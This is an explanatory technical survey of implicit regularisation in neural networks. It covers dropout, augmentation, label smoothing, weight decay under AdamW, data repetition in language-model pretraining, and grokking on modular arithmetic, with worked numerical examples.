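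Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, report that under dropout the input weights of hidden units gather around a few directions, which makes the network simpler, and that training reaches flatter minima. Their theory mainly covers dropout in the last hidden layer. This result and Mori and Mignacco's finding of more independent units can both be true, though they appear to conflict, if the shared directions carry the useful pattern and only the noise differs between units.

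### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each example, such as mirrored or shifted photographs, and gives every copy the original label. Let f̄(x) be the network's average prediction over the copies gx of an input x. With squared error, the average loss over the copies is

(f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f(gx) − f̄(x))².

The first term is the ordinary loss of the averaged prediction. The second penalises variation in the prediction across the altered copies. This penalty is zero for a function that predicts the same for every copy, so augmentation favours invariant functions.

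Suppose that swapping the two inputs in the two-weight model should not change the output. Augmentation then adds a copy (2, 1) of the training example (1, 2), also with target 5. The weights (1, 2) predict 5 for the original and 4 for the copy, so the average squared error is 0.5. Half of this comes from the error of the average prediction, 4.5, and half from the variation between the two predictions. Only the weights (5/3, 5/3) fit both examples exactly. An architecture that forces the two weights to be equal gives the same answer, so here augmentation has the effect of weight sharing.

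Augmentation with the wrong transformation hurts in the same way as a wrong constraint. In the tied-weights case, the second example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, gains a copy with input (0, 1) and the same target. With the copies included, the best weights are (1.6, 1.6) instead of (1, 2), and they predict 4.8 and 1.6 where the targets are 5 and 1. Similarly, turning images upside down is a bad augmentation for handwritten digits because a 6 becomes a 9 but is still labelled 6.

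The function f̄ averages f's predictions over the transformed copies of an input. If the transformations form a complete set, such as a picture and its mirror image, f̄ is invariant. For any loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy, the loss of f̄ is no higher than the average loss of f over the copies. Restricting the search to invariant functions therefore doesn't raise the lowest achievable loss on the augmented training set, provided that the network can represent f̄.

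Augmentation is a soft bias, unlike weight sharing, because its penalty applies only at the training inputs and their copies. A convolutional layer responds to shifts in the same way for every image, whereas a flexible network trained with augmentation can learn to ignore shifts of its training photographs and still react to shifts of an unfamiliar one.

### Small input noise as a smoothness penalty

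Adding random noise to the inputs is the simplest augmentation. Suppose each input coordinate receives independent noise with a small variance σ². To first order, the prediction changes by the noise multiplied by the slope of the function, so the average squared error is about

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇ₓf(x)‖²,

where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Functions that change slowly around the training points have a small penalty. The full expansion has another term of the same order, which contains second derivatives multiplied by f(x) − y, and this term averages out when the predictions are close to the average label.

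Wager and colleagues credit Christopher Bishop with showing in 1995 that small input noise acts as an L2-type penalty. In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the weight vector, so noise of variance σ² gives the penalty σ²‖w‖², which is ridge regression. Adding noise of variance 1 to the example (1, 2) moves the prediction from 5 to 4.17, as the L2 penalty with λ = 1 did. Dropout on the inputs also adds noise, but its spread is proportional to the size of each input, so it gives a rescaled L2 penalty.

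The input-noise penalty, unlike the gradient penalty added by finite-sized training steps, generally does not vanish at a perfect fit, so it can still favour some networks over others when all of them fit every training example.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing alters the targets. With k classes, the correct class gets a target probability of 1 − ε + ε/k in place of 1, and each other class gets ε/k in place of 0. The cross-entropy then equals

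(1 − ε) × the ordinary loss + ε × the average over all classes of −log p,

where p is the predicted probability of each class. The second term is smallest when all classes are equally probable, so it penalises confident predictions.

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the predictions equal these targets, which requires the correct class's output score to exceed every other score by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. Label smoothing therefore favours the same finite gap for every training example, easy or ambiguous, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows.

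### Estimating the penalty from a trained network

For most deep networks nobody can derive the penalty by hand. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* proposes to measure it, using a method called gradient matching. Suppose that the trained weights minimise the training loss L plus some unknown penalty R. At a minimum the two gradients cancel, so

∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ).

The right-hand side is easy to compute. The researchers pick a family of candidate penalties, such as λ‖θ‖², and choose the coefficient that brings the penalty's gradient closest to the right-hand side. They measure the fit by the share of the squared loss gradient that the penalty accounts for.

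The two-weight example shows how this method works and how it can fail. With an L2 penalty of strength 1, the trained weights are (0.83, 1.67) and the loss gradient there is (−1.67, −3.33). The gradient of λ‖w‖² is λ · (1.67, 3.33), so the method recovers λ = 1 exactly. For the dropout solution, (1.67, 0.83), the best coefficient for the same L2 candidate is 1.6, which accounts for only 64% of the squared gradient. Retraining with that L2 penalty gives (0.76, 1.52), which puts most of the weight on the second input, whereas dropout puts most of it on the first. The correct family, λ(w₁² + 4w₂²), matches the gradient exactly.

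The researchers first checked the method on known penalties by training networks with one hidden layer of 200 units under combinations of L1 and L2. They recovered both coefficients accurately at intermediate strengths. Very weak penalties left too little signal to recover the coefficients, and very strong ones pushed most weights close to zero, where the smoothed version of L1 they used is indistinguishable from L2.

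They then tried early stopping in linear regression with ten inputs. The penalty derived by Ali and colleagues is a symmetric 10-by-10 matrix with 55 unknown numbers, but one training run gives only ten equations. They recovered the matrix by combining runs on datasets with the same inputs and different targets. From a single run, they could fit only a diagonal matrix, which differed from the true one. Yet retraining to convergence with this wrong penalty reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly.

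For dropout, they trained 480 networks on MNIST, with three or five hidden layers, and fitted an L2 penalty to each. In narrow networks the fitted coefficient increased at high dropout rates, as one might expect, but in wide ones it stayed flat or fell. The fit was poor throughout. They also retrained ten networks that had used a dropout rate of 0.3, starting each from its original initial weights and replacing dropout with the fitted L2 penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the fitted penalty and 97.86% with neither. The L2 penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' results on text.

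A good fit would not have identified the mechanism either. The method compares gradients at the trained weights, where two different penalties can have the same gradient, as the diagonal matrix shows. The paper recommends retraining with the estimated penalty and removing the suspected cause in controlled experiments. It also warns that an unfinished run can look like regularisation, and the fitted dropout coefficients were still falling late in training.

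The version that uses only the final weights can also miss a preference. If a network fits every example perfectly and the loss gradient is zero, the estimated penalty is zero too. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2) because of a strong preference for small weights, but gradient matching at that point would find no preference.

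## What does weight decay do in a deep network?

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty, and so to a Gaussian prior over the weights. Most large networks are trained with weight decay, but the Gaussian prior is a poor guide to its effect on them, because few are trained with plain gradient descent and many contain layers that cancel out the size of the weights.

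### AdamW and the L2 penalty

Adding the penalty ½λ‖θ‖² to the loss adds λθ to its gradient. With learning rate η (the step size of earlier sections), a gradient descent step becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L,

so the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. Adam breaks this equivalence because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides λθ by the same number. Take two weights of equal size whose typical gradients are 1 and 0.01. The pull towards zero is about 100 times stronger on the second, although the penalty treats them alike.

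AdamW takes the decay out of the division:

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ.

m is the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction, so researchers call this decoupled weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language models.

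Weight decay in AdamW limits how large each weight can be at convergence, rather than adding an L2 penalty to the loss. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, points out that training with decoupled decay can only come to rest where the optimiser's update balances the shrinking. In a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the update has size η and the shrinking has size ηλ|θ|. When |θ| is below 1/λ, the update is larger, so the weight moves until its loss gradient is zero. No weight can settle where |θ| is above 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a version of this for AdamW itself. If full-batch training converges, it ends at a KKT point of the original loss, subject to |θ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight.

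In the single-weight example from the section on penalties, an L2 penalty with λ = 0.5 shrank both signals, 0.3 and 4, by a third. The AdamW limit at that λ is 1/λ = 2, so the signal of 0.3 stays at 0.3 and the signal of 4 becomes 2. In Bayesian terms, the limit is a uniform prior between −1/λ and 1/λ. At the usual λ of 0.1 the limit is 10, which doesn't affect most weights. Apte proves a similar limit for Muon, where constant decay keeps every singular value of a weight matrix at or below 1/λ, and notes that some matrices in transformers can have larger singular values without decay.

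### Weights whose size does not matter

Many architectures contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard size. If all the weights feeding such a layer double, the activations double too, and the normalisation divides the factor of two out again. The network computes the same function. Its loss then satisfies

L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0,

and researchers call these weights scale-invariant.

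An L2 penalty cannot favour one function over another here, because the network can always compute the same function with weights half the size, which cuts the penalty to a quarter. Likewise, a Gaussian prior of any width gives every direction of w the same probability, so changing λ does not change which functions are probable.

Weight decay still affects training. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

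∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c,

so larger weights have smaller gradients. A step of size η changes the direction of w by about η‖∇L(w)‖/‖w‖, and both the smaller gradient and the larger norm reduce this. Doubling the weights therefore cuts the change in direction to a quarter. In effect the learning rate is η/‖w‖².

Differentiating with respect to c instead gives w·∇L(w) = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras every step without decay makes them longer:

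‖w − η∇L‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

The effective learning rate then keeps falling. Weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm at each step, and growth and shrinkage balance when

η‖∇L‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ).

The left side is the size of a step relative to the weights. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step turns the weights by about 1% of their length. Doubling η and halving λ changes nothing once the balance is reached. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) traces the effective learning rate to van Laarhoven (2017) and others, and cites later results in which the product ηλ determines the distribution training settles into.

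*Position* (2025), an audit of measures supposed to predict generalisation, proves that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay computes the same function at every step as a run with an exponentially rising learning rate and a suitable varying decay. The weights in the second run can grow arbitrarily large while its test error stays the same as the first run's, so the norm of these weights cannot explain how well the network generalises.

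This argument depends on normalisation, and an experiment on merging networks (averaging the weights of separately trained ones) supports this. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that in image networks with normalisation, raising the weight decay had much the same effect as raising the learning rate, both on each network's accuracy and on the gain from merging. A fully connected network without normalisation did not show this trend.

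### When the weights get too small

Differentiating the loss a second time shows that its curvature in the scale-invariant weights grows as 1/‖w‖². Halving the weights quadruples the sharpness without changing the function, which is another case of Dinh's objection to flatness as a measure of quality. But gradient descent still becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, turn this into a smallest safe norm,

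‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2),

where ρ is the curvature that the same weights would have at norm 1. If ρ is 100 and η is 0.02, training becomes unstable once the norm falls below 1.

The prediction was tested on a 187-million-weight transformer, a ResNet-50 and small fully connected networks. With stronger weight decay, the training loss jumped suddenly more often. The fully connected networks showed this effect only when they contained normalisation layers. In those networks, the large jumps came when the norm of a normalised layer stayed below a version of the threshold that uses the curvature along the gradient. These jumps are one reason engineers cannot raise weight decay without limit, regardless of its effect on generalisation.

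### Keeping the noise alive in image networks

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case against weight decay as a penalty in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*. They write in the abstract that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften this to "seldom" in the conclusion.

They trained ResNet-18 on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, starting with either a small or a large learning rate and lowering it to the same small value after 250 epochs. Runs with the same λ ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and so the same penalised loss. Their test errors differed, and the best results came only from the large initial learning rate. The penalised loss therefore cannot explain why some solutions were better than others. Weight decay still mattered, since large learning rates worked best in combination with it.

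The proposed explanation is that weight decay keeps the noise in SGD from dying away. Without decay, the noise fades as the network fits its training data and its loss approaches zero. Decay prevents this by stopping the weights from growing, which keeps the loss above zero.

D'Angelo and colleagues then argue that the noise favours particular functions. The gradient on one example is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the weights. They write σ for the typical size of the first factor and J for the second, and conjecture that the average of the noisy weights behaves as if training minimised

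L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖².

The last term is small for networks whose outputs change little when the weights are disturbed. Without weight decay, σ goes to zero and the term disappears. On this account, the useful preference comes from this term, and weight decay keeps σ large enough for it to matter.

A grid of learning rates η and decay strengths λ on Tiny-ImageNet supports part of this. Test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest at about 0.005. ‖J‖ fell steadily as ηλ rose, even past 0.005, where test error got worse, so a smaller ‖J‖ is not always better. The formula is also a conjecture that rests on several approximations. When the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights, the relation between learning rate and ‖J‖ reversed, which they attribute to the change in the noise.

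### One pass over the text

Language models usually see most of their training text once, so each batch is new and the training loss is already an estimate of the loss on unseen text. This leaves little overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million weights, for one pass and found almost no gap between training and validation loss even without decay. Yet the final training loss was lower with λ at 0.1 or 0.3 than without decay, whereas a penalty that works by sacrificing fit would have raised it.

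They suspected that weight decay acts by changing the effective learning rate, although a transformer is not fully scale-invariant. For an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient, the update has a fixed size, so the direction of the weights changes at a rate proportional to η/‖w‖. They recorded this ratio in the runs with decay, then trained a network without decay on a learning-rate schedule that reproduced it. The loss curves matched throughout training. When they instead reproduced η/‖w‖², the right quantity for SGD, training diverged.

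This is a strong result, because it removes weight decay and reproduces its effect on the loss by another route. It also explains why runs with decay look worse at first and better at the end. For a simple linear model, the error after t steps is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²,

where w₀ is the starting point, w* is the best solution, μ is the smallest curvature, and σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise. A higher effective learning rate shrinks the first term faster but raises the second. Early on, the noise term keeps the loss up. As the schedule lowers the learning rate, the noise fades and the faster progress shows.

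Weight decay also helped keep training stable in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most language models train in. The matching worked in 32-bit arithmetic, but the bfloat16 runs without decay diverged. The format keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. In a separate test with a higher learning rate and longer passages of text, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training, while runs with decay were stable.

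### Longer runs and wider networks

If weight decay acts as a second learning-rate setting, its best value should depend on the rest of the training recipe. Under AdamW each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ, so the contribution of an old update fades to about a third after 1/(ηλ) steps. *Power Lines* (2025) expresses this as a fraction of the whole run,

τ = B/(ηλD),

where D is the number of training tokens and B is the number in each batch. The paper fits the best τ as a power law in the number of tokens per weight and solves for λ. A longer run needs less decay, because the same λ would otherwise make the network forget a larger share of its training.

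The choice also changes over a single run. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, show that at equilibrium under AdamW, a typical weight has size √(η/λ) and the relative step size is proportional to √(ηλ). At η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight is about 0.06, far below the limit of 10 in Xie and Li's theorem. When the schedule lowers η towards the end of the run, √(η/λ) falls and the weights keep shrinking.

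Apte avoids this by multiplying the decay by η/η_max, the current learning rate as a share of its peak. The equilibrium size of the weights is then constant, and the decay fades faster than the learning rate. For a loss of ½a(w − c)², ordinary decay ends at ac/(a + λ), while the scaled version ends at the true minimum, c. On a language model with about 930 million weights trained with Muon, the scaled version matched the ordinary run's best validation loss of 2.675 in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer. The gain may not come from removing the pull towards zero, because the two runs also had different effective schedules. The relative step size falls in proportion to η when the weights stay the same size, but only in proportion to √η when they shrink.

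Kosson and colleagues found that decay plays a similar role when engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. A popular rule called μP divides Adam's learning rate by m when the network becomes m times wider. In tests on transformers of up to a billion weights, the best learning rate carried over well only if the researchers also multiplied λ by m, which keeps ηλ constant. μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do, by a margin that grows with width. In the measurements, this held only briefly at the start of training. Afterwards, networks of different widths needed the same relative step size, which a constant ηλ provides.

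None of this work treats weight decay as a preference between functions. This work also implies that a value of λ is hard to interpret without the learning rate η. Some versions of AdamW multiply the weights by 1 − λ instead of 1 − ηλ, so the same λ can shrink the weights by very different amounts.

### Training on the same text many times

When the training text repeats, a language model can lower its loss by memorising it, so weight decay can affect which solution the model learns. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training billion-weight models on 96 billion tokens. When all the tokens were different, decay gave no benefit, and the models converged faster without it. When one billion tokens were repeated 96 times, removing decay badly damaged the validation loss and benchmark scores of ordinary language models, which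 predict each token from those before it. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, were harmed much less. Since the number of training tokens was the same, the difference suggests that decay helped by reducing overfitting rather than by improving optimisation in general.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that the default weight decay of 0.1 fails to prevent overfitting in ordinary language models trained on repeated text, and that results improve steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tried. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best value was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. Without retuning the decay, the larger model would have looked worse than the smaller one.

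Weak decay had also distorted a comparison between diffusion and ordinary language models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. At λ = 0.1 the diffusion model had the better validation loss, 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong decay the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the reported advantage of diffusion models came from comparing them with under-regularised ordinary models. They also retuned the ordinary model's learning rate and number of epochs, so decay may not account for all of its improvement. Strong decay had not removed all of the overfitting, since adding a second loss on randomly masked inputs, a form of data augmentation, lowered the loss by about another 0.03 for the largest models.

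Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition across hundreds of models. They took the usual formula for how loss falls with model size and data, and added the term

P · R · N/U,

where N is the number of weights, U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of extra passes over them. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the fitted coefficient P by about 70%. The price was a higher loss in a single pass at every computing budget. Strong decay should therefore win only when there is enough computing power to repeat the data many times. The researchers checked this by training, for each λ, the model size and number of passes that their formula recommended. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better:

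| Different tokens | Computing budget (10¹⁸ operations) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10 | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10 | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 30 | 18.16 | 16.63 |

Extra computing power soon stopped helping with λ = 0.1 but kept helping with λ = 1.0. This is what one would expect of a textbook regulariser, which worsens the fit to the training data but reduces overfitting. The next section covers grokking, a similar case in which a small network with weight decay moves from memorising to a general rule.

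### A preference that shows after fine-tuning

Han and colleagues found an effect of decay in single-pass training that the validation loss misses. Developers first pretrain a language model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Han and colleagues pretrained models of two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with different values of λ, then fine-tuned each of them on six reasoning datasets. The best λ depended on when they measured:

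| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longest run, λ = 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609, against 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0, but the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 both did better after fine-tuning. Higher decay also helped on five tests of language and common sense and on a safety task. The benefit held when the researchers varied the learning rate in pretraining and the learning rate, batch size and decay in fine-tuning. The table is coarse in places, with only three settings (0, 0.1 and 1.0) for the 4-billion-weight model. The highest value tried for OLMo-2 was 1.0, so OLMo-2's best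 value may be higher. But strong decay lowered scores before fine-tuning, when the long-run model averaged 56% on the language and common-sense tests at λ = 1.0, against 61% at 0.1.

The left-hand optima fit the learning-rate account quite well. Putting the OLMo-2 settings into the formula from *Power Lines*, at the peak learning rate, gives τ of about 0.29 for the short run at λ = 0.6 and 0.25 for the long run at λ = 0.1. The best decay for pretraining fell sixfold, but τ, the share of the run whose updates the weights retain, hardly changed. The decay values that were best after fine-tuning give a smaller τ, about 0.17 and 0.08.

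Han and colleagues offer three explanations for the benefit after fine-tuning. With stronger decay, simple linear classifiers could predict the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the models' internal activations. The gap between training and validation loss also shrank. At λ = 1.0, some of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which lost about half their effective rank, whereas at λ = 0.1 they had nearly full rank.

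Of the effects described here, the change in rank comes closest to showing that weight decay favours a particular kind of solution. Each attention score depends on a product of two weight matrices. As in the squared-weight model, an L2 penalty on the two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product. For matrices, this is a penalty on the nuclear norm, which favours low rank. But this result assumes an L2 penalty, and these models were trained with AdamW, which does not apply one. A second matrix product in the same layers also stayed close to full rank.

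The researchers accept that their mechanisms are only correlations. But they changed nothing except λ, so the effect itself is causal, and decay can alter which model a single pass of training produces even when the loss barely changes. Changing λ also changes the effective learning rate, however, so the experiment does not show that the penalty caused the effect. The control that D'Angelo and colleagues ran on GPT-2 could separate the two. A model would be trained without decay on a schedule that copies the effective learning rate of the run with decay, and then both models would be fine-tuned. If they still performed differently, the shrinking itself would be affecting which function the network learns. The same control on repeated text would show whether strong decay prevents memorising by keeping the weights small or by changing the size of the steps.

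## Can a penalty move a network from memorising to a general rule?

Strong weight decay helped language models trained repeatedly on the same text, but nobody can write down the rules those models learned with and without it. Networks trained on small arithmetic tasks are easier to study because researchers can identify both a memorising solution and a general one inside them.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. It adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is above 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and has to predict the answers to the rest. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

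Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved before about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

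The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, when networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, cutting the training data by one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

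### Two solutions that fit the same table

The memorising solution is a lookup table, which stores an answer for each training pair and has nothing useful to offer for the others. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the general solution from the weights of a one-layer transformer. They had trained it with AdamW on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs. It adds by rotating around a circle:

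1. It turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
4. It adds up these values for several frequencies.

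Wrapping round at 113 needs no extra step, because adding 113 brings the angle back to the same point on the circle. One frequency is not enough in practice, because neighbouring answers score almost the same. For 100 + 50 at frequency k = 1, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and its neighbour, 38, scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

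Nanda and colleagues checked this by replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of these five waves. The test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When they removed the parts of the last hidden layer that carry the waves, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

They also followed the two solutions through training. In the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised, and fitted the training pairs just as well without the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs its training and test losses hardly moved, but removing the frequencies increasingly worsened its fit, because the network was gradually replacing the lookup table with the rule. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the lookup table disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research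 on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures are therefore little help in predicting when an unfamiliar network will generalise.

### Why the rule can be cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch from memorising to a general rule by the weight norm each solution needs. Once every training answer is correct, the cross-entropy loss still pushes the weights up, while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out one computation, is efficient if it gives the correct answer a high score with a small weight norm.

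Suppose the rule needs a norm of 1 to give the correct training answer a score of 1, and the lookup table needs a norm of 2. The two circuits use separate weights and their scores add up. If the network is homogeneous and has κ layers, the total squared norm is

r^(2/κ) + 4m^(2/κ),

where r is the score from the rule and m the score from the lookup table. If the total score has to be 5, the cheapest split with one layer is r = 4 and m = 1. With two layers it is r = 5 and m = 0. This is the same contrast as between the L2 and L1 penalties. On a test pair the lookup table gives its score to a wrong answer, so the network is right whenever r is larger than m.

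Varma and colleagues simulated two such circuits with gradient descent. Grokking appeared when the rule incurred a smaller penalty than the lookup table but was slower to learn. When the rule incurred the larger penalty, test loss never fell. When both circuits were learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

Whether memorising or the general rule has the smaller penalty depends on the amount of training data. A new training pair doesn't increase the penalty on the rule, which already gives the right answer, but it does increase the penalty on the lookup table, which has to store the pair. Memorising should therefore have the smaller penalty when there are very few pairs, and the rule should have it above some critical number.

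Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers, mostly with addition modulo 113:

- **Cost.** Networks that could only memorise, because their labels were random, needed a larger norm for the same score as the training set grew. Networks that relied on the rule did not.
- **Ungrokking.** They took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training on only a small part of the table. Below a critical size, test accuracy fell to almost zero.
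- **Semi-grokking.** In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with a middling test accuracy, such as 83%. The theory allowed for this outcome but did not require it.

The ungrokking result is the most convincing, because Varma and colleagues predicted it and the smaller training set contained no new examples to overwrite the rule. As they had also predicted, the critical size hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, which should affect how fast a network switches but not which circuit the penalty favours. Nanda and colleagues found that networks for addition modulo 53 never generalised with a decay of 1 but did with a decay of 5. This need not contradict the prediction, because a run of limited length cannot distinguish a network that will never switch from one that is switching slowly. Varma and colleagues avoided most of the wait for a slow switch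 by starting from networks that already had the rule.

The account does not explain why the rule is slower to learn. It also treats weight decay as an L2 penalty, although the experiments used AdamW. Most seriously, it relies on weight decay, which the million-step run of Power and colleagues did not use. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent pushes in the same direction, but more slowly.

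### Other penalties, and none

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, obtained grokking on addition modulo 97 with either an L1 penalty or a penalty on the nuclear norm. With L1, the L2 norm of the weights rose while the network generalised. Grokking therefore does not require the L2 norm to fall.

Their theorem describes two phases. While the training error is large, the loss gradient dominates and the network quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits. The weak penalty then slowly moves the weights among the solutions that fit, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength.

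The two-weight example shows both phases. After ten steps with η = 0.1, the weights are close to (1, 2). An L1 penalty of strength λ = 0.01 then moves them along the line of perfect fits towards (0, 2.5), shrinking w₁ by 0.0004 per step. Over about 2,500 steps, the training prediction barely changes while the prediction at the new input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0. If the true rule ignores the first input, this is a small example of grokking. With an L2 penalty, the weights stay near (1, 2) however long training lasts.

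Notsawo and colleagues confirmed this on a larger problem with 100 unknown weights, only five of them non-zero, and 30 measurements. A weak L1 penalty recovered the weights long after the training error had vanished. An L2 penalty with large starting weights also produced a sudden late drop in test error, but the solution was still wrong. They call this "grokking without understanding".

Nanda and colleagues had found that dropout could replace weight decay but that an L1 penalty never produced grokking. The two studies' L1 results may differ because of the penalty's strength, since Nanda and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 10 and 100, while Notsawo and colleagues stress that the penalty must be small. The studies also used different networks and optimisers.

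*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports grokking without weight decay while the weight norm rose, and concludes that neither decay nor a shrinking norm is essential. But these networks were trained partly on the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus, which gave them information about the rule beyond the training answers. Without these probabilities, networks trained by plain Adam did not generalise within 15,000 steps. The run by Power and colleagues is better evidence that a network can find the rule without a penalty, though it took far longer.

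### Holding the norm fixed

All these experiments let the norm change as training went on. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled it directly. They trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 59 and found that, with weight decay of 1, the networks generalised when their norm had fallen to about 55, almost regardless of the amount of data. They then repeated the training but rescaled all the weights after every step, once the network had memorised, to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 90% test accuracy:

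| Held norm, relative to normal | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so generalising does not require a particular norm. In a finer sweep the delay grew exponentially up to a ratio of 1.25, roughly doubling for each extra 10% of norm, and then grew more slowly. A few runs at 1.30 had not finished after 30,000 steps, but all did when given more time. The one exception was the smallest task, addition modulo 31, where networks held at 0.85 did not generalise within the budget.

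The effective learning rate also cannot account for the 19-fold difference in delay. It changes by a factor of only about 1.5 over this range of norms, and raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

The rescaling undoes AdamW's decay, so the networks found the rule without an overall drop in their weight norm. This fits the efficiency account, because at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit gives higher scores and a lower loss. It does not fit the simpler explanation that networks can generalise only after the norm falls.

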